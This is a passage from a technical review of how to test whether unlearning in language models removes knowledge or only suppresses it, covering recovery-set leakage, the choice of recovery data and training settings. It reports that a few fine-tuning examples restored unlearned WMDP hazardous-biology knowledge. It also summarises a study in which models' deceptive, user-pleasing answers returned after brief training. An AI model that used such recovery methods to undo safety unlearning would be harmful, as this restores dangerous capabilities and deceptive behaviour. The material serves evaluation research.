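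For WMDP, Hu and colleagues showed GPT-4 each question and told it not to write anything containing the answer. Because GPT-4 might do so anyway, they used a second prompt to find and remove such text. This should catch most direct answers, but background material chosen to suit a question can also help a capable model work out the answer. The WMDP result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the TOFU result because there is no comparison with a model that was never trained on the forgotten material.

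The earlier *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had less protection against this problem. It fine-tuned Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model on excerpts from the first three Harry Potter novels. After training on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the model was nearly as familiar with Harry Potter as the original Llama 2. Hu and colleagues objected that the excerpts directly answered some of the test prompts, such as one about who Harry's friends are. The scoring made this worse, because GPT-4 gave credit for any name or detail that was unique to the series and not in the prompt, and a model can learn some of these from almost any page of the novels.

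In a separate test, Lynch and colleagues put a summary of the series in the prompt and tried to leave out the test answers. Their one-paragraph version still names Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley as Harry's friends, which would answer the same prompt. A tester therefore needs to search the text systematically for answers.

### A procedure for excluding and checking

The published studies use several useful safeguards, but no single study uses all of them. The steps below combine the studies' methods with recommendations based on their weaknesses.

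| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Keep the writer of the recovery set from seeing the probes | Recommendation |
| List every probe answer with its aliases and spellings | Recommendation |
| Delete every item that contains one of them | Hu and colleagues |
| Delete items that imply an answer | Deeb and Roger for near-duplicates; otherwise a recommendation |
| Give a never-trained model the whole set as context and ask the probe questions | Recommendation |
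| Fine-tune a never-trained model on the set and confirm that it stays at chance | Hu and colleagues; Deeb and Roger |

A writer who knows the questions may drift towards the answers, even while trying to avoid them. It is safer to give the writer of the recovery set, whether a person or a language model, only a list of topics, and have someone else keep the answers and carry out the deletions. The text may then be less relevant to the probes, but the tester can compensate by asking for more of it.

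**Listing and deleting.** The list should include nicknames, initials, translations, adjectives formed from place names, and numbers written as words. For example, a search for "Hermione" would miss Viktor Krum's "Herm-own-ninny" in the fourth Harry Potter novel. The search should cover questions as well as answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that ask for TOFU authors' full names, but one of its recovery sets asks other questions about the same authors by name. One item asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and gives the answer Kuwait City. The matching probe asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, which the recovery question already contains.

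That set would fail an exclusion check, and any names it brought back would be poor evidence of hidden knowledge. But it brought back fewer than a set without the names, so the leak does not explain Yoon and colleagues' main finding that similar wording matters more than a shared topic.

Deleting the whole item is better than blanking out the answer, because the rest of the sentence may reveal it. Different wordings of one fact must also stay in the same set. The WMDP forget sets that Xiao and colleagues used contain three short sentences for each question, so splitting them by sentence could put one wording of a fact in the recovery set and another in the probe set.

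**Looking for implications.** Some items reveal an answer without containing it. A similarity filter like the one Deeb and Roger used for WMDP-Deduped finds near-duplicates, and they read pairs just below its cut-off to check that it was strict enough. But such a filter can miss facts that imply each other when they are worded quite differently. For example, a sentence naming Xavier Ross as Camila Flores's husband also reveals who Ross's wife is. These invented people come from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), which defines deep unlearning as forgetting a fact so thoroughly that it cannot be deduced by any rule from the facts that remain.

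*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target fact to the premises that would let someone deduce it. A tester can check a recovery set the same way, by writing down which combinations of facts would be enough to work out the answer to each probe, then searching the set for those facts. A language model can help with the search, though it will make mistakes. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark that combines multi-step reasoning questions with recovery tests, lists its reliance on language models as judges among its limitations.

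**Checking in context.** The next step is to put the whole recovery set in the prompt of a capable model that doesn't know the facts, and ask it the probe questions. It should do no better than it did without the set. This adapts a check by Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) in *FictionalQA*, a dataset about invented events, but reverses the desired result. They had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the relevant document, to find questions that it could answer without the document.

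The model should be allowed to reason at length, and its explanation can show which items leaked. The strongest models can already answer questions about well-known facts without seeing the set. Replacing the names in the set and the questions with invented ones can help, but it can also hide clues that the real names contain.

**Checking by fine-tuning.** A model can also learn things from fine-tuning that it fails to work out from a prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unnamed place, "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris, although no training document said so. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was instead given up to 200 of the distance examples in the prompt.

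The comparison was unequal because the fine-tuning used about 5,000 examples for each city, and the researchers did not let the model reason in writing when it had the examples in its prompt. A recovery set of a few hundred varied sentences is much less likely to leak in this way, but the result shows that a clean context check is not enough. A clean fine-tuning check is not enough either, because the same study found this kind of learning unreliable, particularly in smaller models. A small model may pass the fine-tuning check even though a stronger one could spot the leak in context.

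The fine-tuned comparison model should be as similar as possible to the unlearned one and go through the same training, with the same learning rates and number of steps. A tester who reports the unlearned model's best result should compare it with the comparison model's best result, as in Deeb and Roger's birthday control. It also helps to plant an obvious leak in a copy of the recovery set and see whether the checks catch it. If they miss it, a clean result on the real set is only weak evidence that the set has no leaks.

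When no never-trained model exists, as is usually the case for facts from pretraining, an older model can sometimes substitute if its training data ends before the events in question. However, a weaker model is worse at picking up leaks. Without a substitute, the tester has to rely on deletion and the context check, and should report that the fine-tuning check is missing.

### A worked example with ten invented authors

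Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on six facts about each of ten invented authors, including their home towns, and then makes it forget all sixty. The tester wants to know whether the home towns are still in the weights. The ten towns are the probe answers, and the sentences stating the other fifty facts are the first draft of the recovery set. The table shows a sentence or two about each author.

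| Author | Home town | Sentence in the draft | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Varnholt | Brask | Varnholt published her first novel in 1987. | Keep |
| Tomas Verrick | Tolmen | Verrick worked as a night porter. | Keep |
| Maren Oskvik | Pell | Oskvik won the Pell Harbour Prize. | Cut: contains the town's name |
| Dario Quenby | Lissow | Quenby's memoir is called *A Lissovian Boyhood*. | Cut: contains a form of the name |
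| Anneke Roswald | Sankt Orlin | Roswald left St. Orlin at eighteen. | Cut: contains another spelling |
| Hallam Dray | Ninebridge | Dray's home town is named after its nine bridges. | Cut: implies the name |
| Pavel Imrie | Harnmouth | Imrie set his first novel in his home town. | Keep |
| Pavel Imrie | Harnmouth | Imrie's first novel follows a pilot at the mouth of the river Harn. | Cut: implies the name when combined with the sentence above |
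| Celia Thornby | Vantry | Thornby's father repaired clocks. | Keep |
| Joss Kellan | Vantry | Kellan grew up two streets away from Thornby. | Cut: links two probes |
| Orla Fenmarsh | Dunmarrow | Fenmarsh won a spelling contest at school. | Keep |

A plain search for the names of the ten towns finds the sentence about Oskvik, who won a prize named after Pell. The prize doesn't prove that she grew up there, but the sentence should still be removed because training on it would teach the model to connect her with "Pell", the correct answer. The search also falsely flags "spelling", which contains the letters of "Pell". It finds the sentences about Quenby and Roswald only if the list of answers includes other forms of the names. The sentence about Dray contains no form of "Ninebridge", so someone has to notice what it implies.

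The leak about Imrie is the hardest to see. Neither sentence gives away Harnmouth on its own, but together they place his home town at the mouth of the Harn, and a model that knows how Plymouth and Falmouth got their names could guess the town's name from that. The context check should reveal the leak if the model explains its answer. The tester can fix it by cutting the sentence about the river, provided no other sentence mentions the river, and should then repeat the check.

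The sentence linking Kellan and Thornby could lead the tester to count one recovered fact twice, even though it doesn't reveal Vantry to a model that never knew it. If the unlearned model recovers Thornby's home town, it could use the link to infer Kellan's. Removing the sentence may not help, because the model learned the link before unlearning and may still know it. The tester should therefore ask about only one of the two authors. This leaves 44 sentences in the recovery set and nine probes.

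The form of the questions can also leak information about the answers. Suppose the tester instead used RTT and trained the model on the home towns of some of the authors. If the wrong options in the probe questions came from those towns, the model could rule them out and do better than chance without knowing the answers. The wrong options should be towns that the recovery set never mentions, or the tester can ask for the town without giving options.

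The developer can easily get the never-trained model here by using a copy from before the fine-tuning on the ten authors. But with nine four-option questions, a model that guesses will get at least three right about 40% of the time, so the test could miss a small leak. A real test needs more authors or open questions, where the chance of guessing "Brask" is practically zero.

Invented facts also have the drawback that no public articles cover them. For Ilse Varnholt, the tester therefore can't copy the WMDP design and has to use sentences from the forget set or write new ones. Hu and colleagues left TOFU out of BLUR's recovery data because everything in TOFU is fictional, and they found it hard to grade how relevant other texts were to it.

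### What a tester cannot split this way

Skills are the clearest case where a recovery set can't avoid teaching what was forgotten. Deeb and Roger give the example of a developer who wants a model to forget how to code. Any programming exercises that might bring the skill back would also teach some of it, and the probe exercises would draw on the same abilities. A model that had never learned to code would improve too, so the tester could only compare how much the two models gained, which has the same baseline problem as relearning time. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* likewise covers only explicit facts and the reasoning that connects them.

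Closely linked facts are also hard to divide between the recovery set and the probe set, because the model can work out some from the others even if unlearning removed them. In a family tree, a few relationships determine many others, and in a list of monarchs, each reign usually begins in the year the previous one ended. The tester can avoid this problem by keeping each linked group in a single set. This works for a hundred unrelated families but not for one royal house, where the whole forget set may be a single group. The tester then has to leave the entire group out of the recovery set and use text about something else.

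Sometimes a probe question hints at its own answer. A model that was never trained on facts about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti could still guess from his surname that he was born in Kuwait City. Removing items from the recovery set can't prevent this. Before any recovery training, the tester should try every probe question on both the never-trained model and a capable outside model that wasn't trained on the facts, and drop any question that either can answer from the wording alone.

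## Which recovery data brings facts back: same topic, same wording or unrelated text

A recovery set that leaves out the answers being tested can contain other facts about the forgotten people, similar questions about different people, or unrelated text. Suppressed facts may return after training on one of these but stay hidden after training on another, so a poor choice can make suppression look like removal. Results from published experiments conflict on which kind works best.

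### Closer topics seemed to recover more

For BLUR, released in June 2025, Hu and colleagues prepared recovery sets with three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject. They made these sets for WMDP, Harry Potter trivia and RWKU, a benchmark of questions about 200 famous people.

| Forgotten facts | Close text | Middle text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | The character Harry Potter | Wizards and magic in general | Lorem Ipsum |
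| WMDP | Background to 15 of the benchmark's questions | College biology | Lorem Ipsum |
| RWKU | Films and celebrities loosely related to the forgotten people | Car brands | Lorem Ipsum |

Lorem Ipsum is the meaningless mock Latin that designers use as filler. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between training the model to stay close to the original model on the retain set and training it to move away from the original on the forget set. The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same word order, in the new answer.

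| Facts and method | After unlearning | After close text | After middle text | After Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
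| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that recovery is stronger when the fine-tuning text is closer to the forgotten subject. The Harry Potter and WMDP results support this, but the RWKU results hardly do. On RWKU, text about cars restored answers about celebrities roughly as well as text about other celebrities did, and slightly better after NPO. Fine-tuning on Lorem Ipsum lowered all three RWKU scores, although the paper describes an improvement for every dataset and method.

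The score also can't separate knowledge from fluency. On WMDP questions, gradient ascent left the model writing near-gibberish, with a perplexity of 229 compared with 1.5 for the original (perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a reference model). Some of the gain may therefore be restored fluency, as in the earlier WMDP experiment. On the same questions, the SCRUB model still wrote fairly normally, with a perplexity of 3.3, and the three recovery sets gave similar results.

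### Equal training removed most of the difference

Yoon and colleagues found two further problems in February 2026. BLUR's recovery sets differ in size, and each model trained for one pass through its set, so models with larger sets got more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so measuring it only at the end can miss the peak. On WMDP after NPO, the close and middle sets gave the same number of updates, but the model trained on the middle set had recovered more after two steps and less by the end.

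They repeated the comparison for gradient ascent and NPO, this time giving every recovery set the same number of steps within each benchmark: nine for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and four for RWKU. They scored the model after every step and reported the best result. Close text lost most of its advantage. The middle sets often did nearly as well, and for Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum matched the other two.

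This result weakens the case that topic matters, but gives little evidence about what matters instead. Yoon and colleagues suggest wording. They calculated each BLUR set's similarity to the forget set, and for Harry Potter the values were 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182. These close values fit the equal recovery, but they vary too little to test whether wording explains it. It is also unclear what Lorem Ipsum brought back, since the score still measured word overlap with the original model's answers.

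### The same people or the same question

The TOFU experiment separates topic from wording much better. Yoon and colleagues made a Llama-2-7b model forget ten invented authors, then tested it on questions that give an author's birthplace and birth date and ask for the full name. One recovery set contained all the other questions about the same ten authors, on subjects such as their genres and awards. The other contained full-name questions worded the same way as the test questions, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

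To measure the similarity of two sentences, they used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here d is the edit distance and |s| is the length of a string. Suppose the probe question is "Where was Dray born?", which has 20 characters. Changing it to "Where was Imrie born?", which has 21, takes four edits, so the similarity is 1 − 4/21, or 0.81. Changing it to "Did Dray marry?" takes 13 edits, so the similarity is 1 − 13/20, or 0.35. The question about a different author is much closer because the name is only a small part of the sentence. The similarity of two datasets is the average over all pairs of sentences. It was 0.451 for the same-worded questions about other authors and 0.235 for the other questions about the same authors.

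The same-worded set brought back more names after all three unlearning methods:

- **Gradient ascent:** After 50 unlearning steps, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, however long the run. The same-worded questions brought names back after a few updates.
- **NPO:** The same-worded questions again recovered more, at each stage of unlearning.
- **SCRUB:** This method hid the names soonest, but the same-worded questions brought them back completely.

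In one group of runs, the model produced 20% of the names after 11 steps on the same-worded set and 80% after 23 steps. On the other set, it still produced none after 47 steps. The answers can't have come from the recovery data, because a model trained on TOFU without the ten authors produced none of the names after the same training on either set.

This comparison is still confounded, because the questions in the successful set share both their wording and their purpose with the probes, which also ask for a name. The model may have relearned how to respond to requests for names in general, not only to one phrasing. A cleaner comparison would include questions that ask for other authors' names in completely different words. Deeb and Roger's MMLU experiment has the same limitation, because its recovery and probe questions covered different subjects but were all multiple choice.

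### Two tests outside TOFU

Yoon and colleagues also tested facts that the model had learned in pretraining. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7b forget Harry Potter trivia and probed it with ten similarly worded questions, such as what the Invisibility Cloak is. One recovery set was BLUR's prose about Harry Potter. The other contained matching questions about other fictional worlds, such as what Bilbo Baggins's ring is.

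Fine-tuning on the prose had little effect, even though the prose wholly or partly answered five of the ten probes. Fine-tuning on the questions about other worlds raised the scores strongly, sometimes above those of the original model. Scores above the original suggest that some of the gain came from style, since GPT-4o graded how well each response answered the question, and these questions had taught the model to give short, direct answers. They were also closer in format to the probes than the prose was.

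In the other test, unlearning was meant to remove WMDP's biology papers, and the probes were five questions about ACE, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. For one recovery set, the researchers took sentences from one of these papers and replaced the key terms with nonsense. The altered text says ACE is known for its role in the "orbital shear cascade protocol". The second set copied the form of the probe questions but used unrelated words.

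After about 24 steps, the altered paper had restored the answers almost completely, while the imitation questions had done much less. Recovery data therefore seems to work better when it resembles the text used in unlearning than when it resembles the test. The altered paper can't have taught the model the right answers, since it gave wrong ones. But it still names ACE repeatedly, so it shares both a topic and sentence structure with the forgotten text. With only five questions, this evidence is suggestive at best.

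### Unlearning hid the sentence more than the name

Why would a question about one author bring back another author's name? Yoon and colleagues divide each answer into template words, which recur across many answers, and key words, which carry the forgotten fact. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", the name is the key part and the rest is template. They then compare the average loss on the two parts:

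Loss ratio = L_template / L_keyword

If the loss is 6 on the template and 2 on the name, the ratio of template loss to name loss is 3, so unlearning has made the template much harder for the model to produce than the name. A ratio of 1 would mean that both are equally hard. In the experiments, the ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Every answer about a name uses much the same template, so the effects of unlearning accumulate on it, while each name appears in only a few answers.

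They tested this explanation by including the answer's template in the prompt, up to the word "is". The unlearned model then gave the correct name about 90% of the time, so the names were still available and the model mainly failed to begin the sentence that leads to them. Training on other authors' names restores its ability to begin that sentence. By the same reasoning, rewording the forget set before unlearning should make recovery harder, and it did in their experiments.

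This explanation fits TOFU especially well because its answers are repetitive. Ordinary prose has no single template whose loss could rise in this way, so the effect may be weaker when a model has to forget knowledge from articles or books.

### Recovery without any forgotten items

Some models have regained unlearned knowledge after further training on data they were never supposed to forget. In the best-controlled experiment, reported in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training pictures in ten classes. They then used several methods to make the classifiers forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, the classifiers recognized about 50% of those pictures. After further training on the retain set alone, which excluded the 500 pictures, accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%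 for many of the methods.

A classifier trained from scratch without the 500 pictures also got about 50% right, because it had learned from other aeroplanes. It stayed at 50% after the same further training. The retain set alone therefore doesn't teach a model to recognize the unusual pictures, and the unlearned models must have kept some information from them.

The effect depended on the choice of pictures. With typical aeroplanes, unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved alike, presumably because any good classifier recognizes such pictures even without training on them. The retain data was also closely related to the unlearned pictures, since it included the other 4,500 aeroplanes.

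Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, used MUSE-News, a benchmark in which a Llama-2 model learns BBC articles and then has to forget some of them. Klochkov unlearned those articles and then trained the model on general instructions and responses that were unlikely to overlap with the news.

| Measure | Original model | Model trained without the articles | After unlearning | After instruction training |
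|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about forgotten articles | 64.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| Exact continuation of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.0 | not measured | 33.2 | 40.8 |

The rise in MMLU shows that unlearning had damaged the model's general ability to answer questions and that the instruction data repaired it. This could explain some of the gain on the forgotten articles, but probably not all of it, because scores rose by 17.9 points on the forgotten articles and only 2.2 on the retained ones. However, the retained scores had less room to rise. A stronger test would give the same instruction training to the model that never saw the articles.

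The exact wording of the MUSE-News articles hardly came back, so a test that measured only exact continuation would have shown almost no recovery. In an earlier benign-relearning experiment, fine-tuning on general facts about Harry Potter's characters brought back memorized passages almost word for word. That model had memorized only eight paragraphs, whereas the MUSE-News forget set contains 3.3 million tokens.

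### Experiments in which indirect data did little

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared several recovery mixtures and found that most of those that left out the forgotten items recovered very little. They made Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 TOFU authors, then trained it for one pass through each mixture. They measured recovery by extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can finish the rest word for word. A score of 0.8 means that the model needed only the first fifth.

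| Recovery data | Model retrained without the authors | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| Retain set | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Forget set | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 |
| Reworded forget set | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| Forget and retain data in equal parts | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| Whole forget set and whole retain set | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that access to the forgotten examples makes recovery strong. But the forget set alone also had almost no effect, even though it contains the tested answers. If training directly on the answers doesn't bring them back, the training is too weak to show that other data doesn't work. The combined set was also ten times as large as the forget set, because it added the full retain set's 3,600 questions to the forget set's 400. Yoon and colleagues found the same problem in BLUR. The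 reworded set has a further disadvantage, because extraction strength measures only recovery of the original wording.

The learning rate was also close to the minimum needed for recovery. When Chen and colleagues halved it for the full mixture, the RMU model reached only 0.047 instead of 0.461.

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that some unrelated text does not restore lost knowledge. The study covered unlearning methods that, like RMU, change a model's activations on forgotten subjects. The researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on five to 1,000 samples from the WMDP forget set, related papers or code, or Wikipedia. Small numbers of samples from the forget set or the related material restored the knowledge, but Wikipedia text did not.

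The learning rate was 20 times the one in Chen and colleagues' mixture comparison, and the other sets worked under the same settings, so weak training can't explain this failure. However, Dang and colleagues had also used Wikipedia text as the retain set during unlearning. The method had preserved the model's activations on such text, so further training on it was unlikely to change the model much.

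The recovery data also did not have to match the forgotten topic. A version of the method with a random target direction had lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.9% to 26.8%. Training on five samples from the biology forget set raised it to 59.0%, and training on five from the cybersecurity forget set raised it to 58.1%. The method had unlearned both subjects together, so undoing its effect on one apparently undid most of its effect on the other. Biology samples were less effective at restoring cybersecurity accuracy, raising it only from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% in the original model.

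### What explains the conflict

The number of updates and the learning rate explain some of the disagreement, but the condition of the model after unlearning seems to explain more. The evidence comes from another experiment by Chen and colleagues, who trained other unlearned copies of Llama-3.2-1B for one pass over the retain set at the same learning rate. The general score in this table combines nine measures of retained performance and is about 0.60 for a retrained model.

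| Method | Authors forgotten | General score after unlearning | Extraction strength after unlearning | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2 | 0.594 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.276 |
| Gradient ascent | 20 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.392 |
| NPO | 2 | 0.595 | 0.181 | 0.148 |
| NPO | 10 | 0.464 | 0.101 | 0.212 |
| NPO | 20 | 0.402 | 0.096 | 0.285 |

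The retrained models stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 after the same training, so the increases reflect knowledge that the unlearned models had kept. Recovery was large in models whose general performance had been damaged by unlearning, and absent in the others. Two NPO models that had unlearned the same 20 authors also show this difference. Retain data raised extraction strength from 0.096 to 0.285 in the damaged model, but only from 0.085 to 0.097 in the model from the mixture comparison, which had kept a general score of 0.568.

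The pattern holds across all 18 such models when gradient difference and the larger Llama-3.2-3B are included. Eight had a general score no more than 2% below the retrained model's, and training them on the retain set changed their extraction strength by between −0.03 and +0.06. The other ten had lost about 15% or more of their general score, and the same training raised their extraction strength by 0.11 to 0.40. Most of the eight undamaged models had unlearned only two authors, so the size of the forget set could explain some of the difference. But Llama-3.2-3B was also undamaged after unlearning 10 or 20 authors with NPO, and training on the retain set still recovered very little.

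Data may bring forgotten facts back when unlearning has also made the model worse at handling that data, because training on it repairs the damage and the hidden facts return too. This would explain most of these results. In TOFU, unlearning had damaged the template for answering questions about names, so training on other questions about names repaired it. Klochkov's model had become worse at answering questions in general, and training on general instructions helped recover the facts. Dang and colleagues' method had protected Wikipedia text, so training on Wikipedia had no damage to repair.

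The explanation has exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B kept its full general score after RMU was used to unlearn two authors, yet training on retain data raised extraction strength from 0.075 to 0.237. Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers recovered the forgotten pictures even though many of the classifiers still performed well on new images. Very severe damage can also prevent recovery. Gradient ascent reduced Zephyr-7B to chance on both MMLU and WMDP's questions about cybersecurity, the forgotten subject, and one pass through the retain data restored neither score.

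Recovery also depends on the unlearning method. On TOFU, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse or to say "I don't know" regained nearly all the names within a few steps of training on text with the same wording. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer names. This may be because refusals follow a template, which makes them easy to undo.

Fine-tuning on retain data alone can leave much hidden knowledge undetected. After RMU was used to unlearn 20 authors from Llama-3.2-3B, Chen and colleagues measured an extraction strength of 0.034. Training on the retain set raised it to only 0.058, slightly below the 0.064 of a retrained model, so a tester who used only retain data might have concluded that the facts were gone. Training on the retain and forget sets together raised it to 0.810. That mixture contains the answers, but the retrained model reached only 0.075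 with the same training, so most of the difference must come from knowledge the unlearned model had kept.

### Which recovery sets to run

No single kind of recovery data works for every unlearning method, so a tester should use at least two kinds and preferably three. The probes might ask, for example, where Ilse Varnholt and other invented novelists grew up.

| Recovery set | Example | What it adds |
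|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question about other people | Where did Tomas Verrick grow up? | Undoes suppression tied to a type of question or answer |
| Text about the forgotten subject, in another form | An article on Varnholt's novels that doesn't mention her home town | Undoes suppression triggered by names or subject matter |
| General instructions | Summarize this recipe | Shows whether routine fine-tuning would bring the facts back |

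The first set is the most important when the forgotten material consists of questions and answers. If the tester has some of the forgotten items, the set should come from those, as in RTT, because unlearning has certainly affected them. Questions about people the model was meant to remember are a substitute, but training on them may recover little if unlearning left those answers intact.

When the model has unlearned articles or research papers, the second set matters more, and its text should resemble those documents in style. The earlier WMDP experiments with background articles are an example. If there is time for only two sets, these two are the better choice because they are more likely to bring back whatever the method suppressed.

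The third set, general instructions, matters most to a developer who plans to release the model or let customers fine-tune it. Yoon and colleagues point out that a company could screen customers' training data for forbidden topics and still miss harmless-looking data that undoes the unlearning. General instructions also help with interpreting the other runs. If training on them raises scores on retained and forgotten questions equally, the model may just have become better at answering questions.

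Before training, the tester can compare the loss of the original and unlearned models on each set. If unlearning hardly changed the loss on a set, training on it may have nothing to repair, and a failure to recover facts would be weak evidence that they were removed. Each run should start from a separate copy of the unlearned model, so that the tester can tell which data brought the facts back. The runs should also have the same number of updates and be scored at the same points in training, and the tester should check each set for leakage.

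## How many items, how many steps and which training settings

The same recovery set can bring back nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on how the tester trains on it. If the training is too weak, suppressed facts stay hidden and look removed. Overly aggressive training damages the model and so makes it fail the probe questions. A tester who trains the unlearned model for longer than the comparison models may mistake the effect of the extra training for recovery.

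Deeb and Roger's settings are a sensible baseline because fine-tuning with them recovered facts from pretraining after three quite different unlearning methods. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the recovery set. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the optimizer is the rule that turns the loss into updates. The notation 1e-7 means 0.0000001.

| Setting | Value |
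|---|---|
| Items in the recovery set | 628 |
| Epochs | 6, with a score after each and the best one reported |
| Learning rates | 1e-7, 2e-7, 4e-7, 8e-7, 1.6e-6 and 3.2e-6 |
| Optimizer | Lion |
| Format of recovery items and probes | Multiple choice |
| Text that counts towards the loss | Question, answer letter and answer |
| Repeats | 2, with different probe sets |

This makes 12 runs and 72 scores for each unlearned model. Every unlearning method got the same sweep.

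### How many items

Fine-tuning on very few items can be enough to recover unlearned knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the released RMU copy of Zephyr-7B and a copy they had treated with NPO. They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common safety-training method, to teach a third copy to refuse questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

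| Method | Before recovery training | 5 forget-set examples | 10 retain-set examples | 1,000 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | Full recovery |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | Full recovery |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | Full recovery |

Ten texts from the retain set, which covers general biology, can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens, so the RMU model must have kept most of the knowledge. The main advantage of a small recovery set is that it can contain few of the test answers, which makes a positive result easy to interpret.

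A negative or partial result from a small set is much weaker evidence. After ten examples, the NPO model was still almost 12 points below the original, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that NPO had removed part of the knowledge. The runs with 1,000 examples suggest suppression instead. However, a thousand biology texts could also teach a model something relevant, and Łucki and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no comparison model that had never been trained on the knowledge.

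Large fine-tuning sets are safest when the facts are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger see this as the main advantage of their design, because other fine-tuning tests have to stay small or risk leakage. However, a larger fine-tuning set leaves fewer facts for the probe set.

### A model that held after ten items and not after twenty-five

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, varied the number of items in finer steps, but they studied a behaviour rather than facts. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1, answered questions correctly when asked neutrally but often endorsed a user's wrong answer when instructed to please the user. The researchers trained the models to answer under this instruction as they did when asked neutrally.

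They then tried to bring the behaviour back by training on pairs of a pressured question and a deceptive answer, with one pair per update. Some runs used exact pairs from the forget set, and others used pairs about new questions. The table shows how often the models endorsed the false claim on held-out questions. Before unlearning, the rates were 71.1% for QwQ and 63.1% for R1.

| Model | Recovery pairs | Before recovery training | After 10 pairs | After 25 pairs |
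|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Exact | 1.1% | 65.2% | 85.7% |
| QwQ, merged weights | Exact | not given | 2.2% and 3.3% | 88.3% |
| QwQ | New questions | 1.1% | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| R1 | Exact | 4.9% | 82.5% | 56.3% |
| R1 | New questions | 4.9% | 80.6% | 63.1% |

The second row shows the danger of stopping early. Tang and Khanna had used LoRA for the unlearning, so its effect was in a small set of added weights. In most runs, they then continued training those weights. For the second row, they merged the added weights into the model, as a developer would before releasing it, and trained a new set. After ten pairs, the merged model endorsed the false claim on only 2% to 3% of the questions in each of two runs. Ending the test there would have made the unlearning look robust, but after 25 pairs the rate was higher than before unlearning.

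The count of ten is also misleading. Only three of QwQ's first ten exact pairs involved pleasing a user, which is what the held-out questions mostly measured. The other seven were about a different kind of deception, in which the model plays a persona and misstates a fact. The researchers also unlearned two more copies of QwQ using a different selection of examples. After training on the ten exact pairs, the rates for these copies were only 2.6% and 18.3%, but ten pairs that all involved pleasing a user produced a rate of 79.9%. A tester reporting the size of a recovery set should therefore count the items that resemble the probes.

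The exact pairs contain the answers that the models had unlearned, so training on them measures how easily a model can be taught the behaviour again. The high rates in the table therefore do not show that the behaviour had stayed in the weights. Testing on different questions doesn't solve this, because a model can learn a general habit of agreeing with the user from a few examples. When Tang and Khanna trained the original QwQ on the same ten pairs, it endorsed false claims on 43.6% of the questions where it had been honest.

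### How many steps

The number of items and the number of updates are easy to confuse. They are related by

Updates = items × epochs / batch size

where the batch size is the number of items that the model processes before each update. Łucki and colleagues used three epochs and a batch size of one, so ten examples meant 30 updates and 1,000 examples meant 3,000. The full recovery of their NPO model may therefore be due to the longer training and not to the larger variety of examples. A tester who wants to know which it was can train on the ten examples for 3,000 updates as well.

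Chen and colleagues measured how longer training on the whole forget and retain sets together affected their models that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors. The scores are again extraction strengths, where higher means more recovery.

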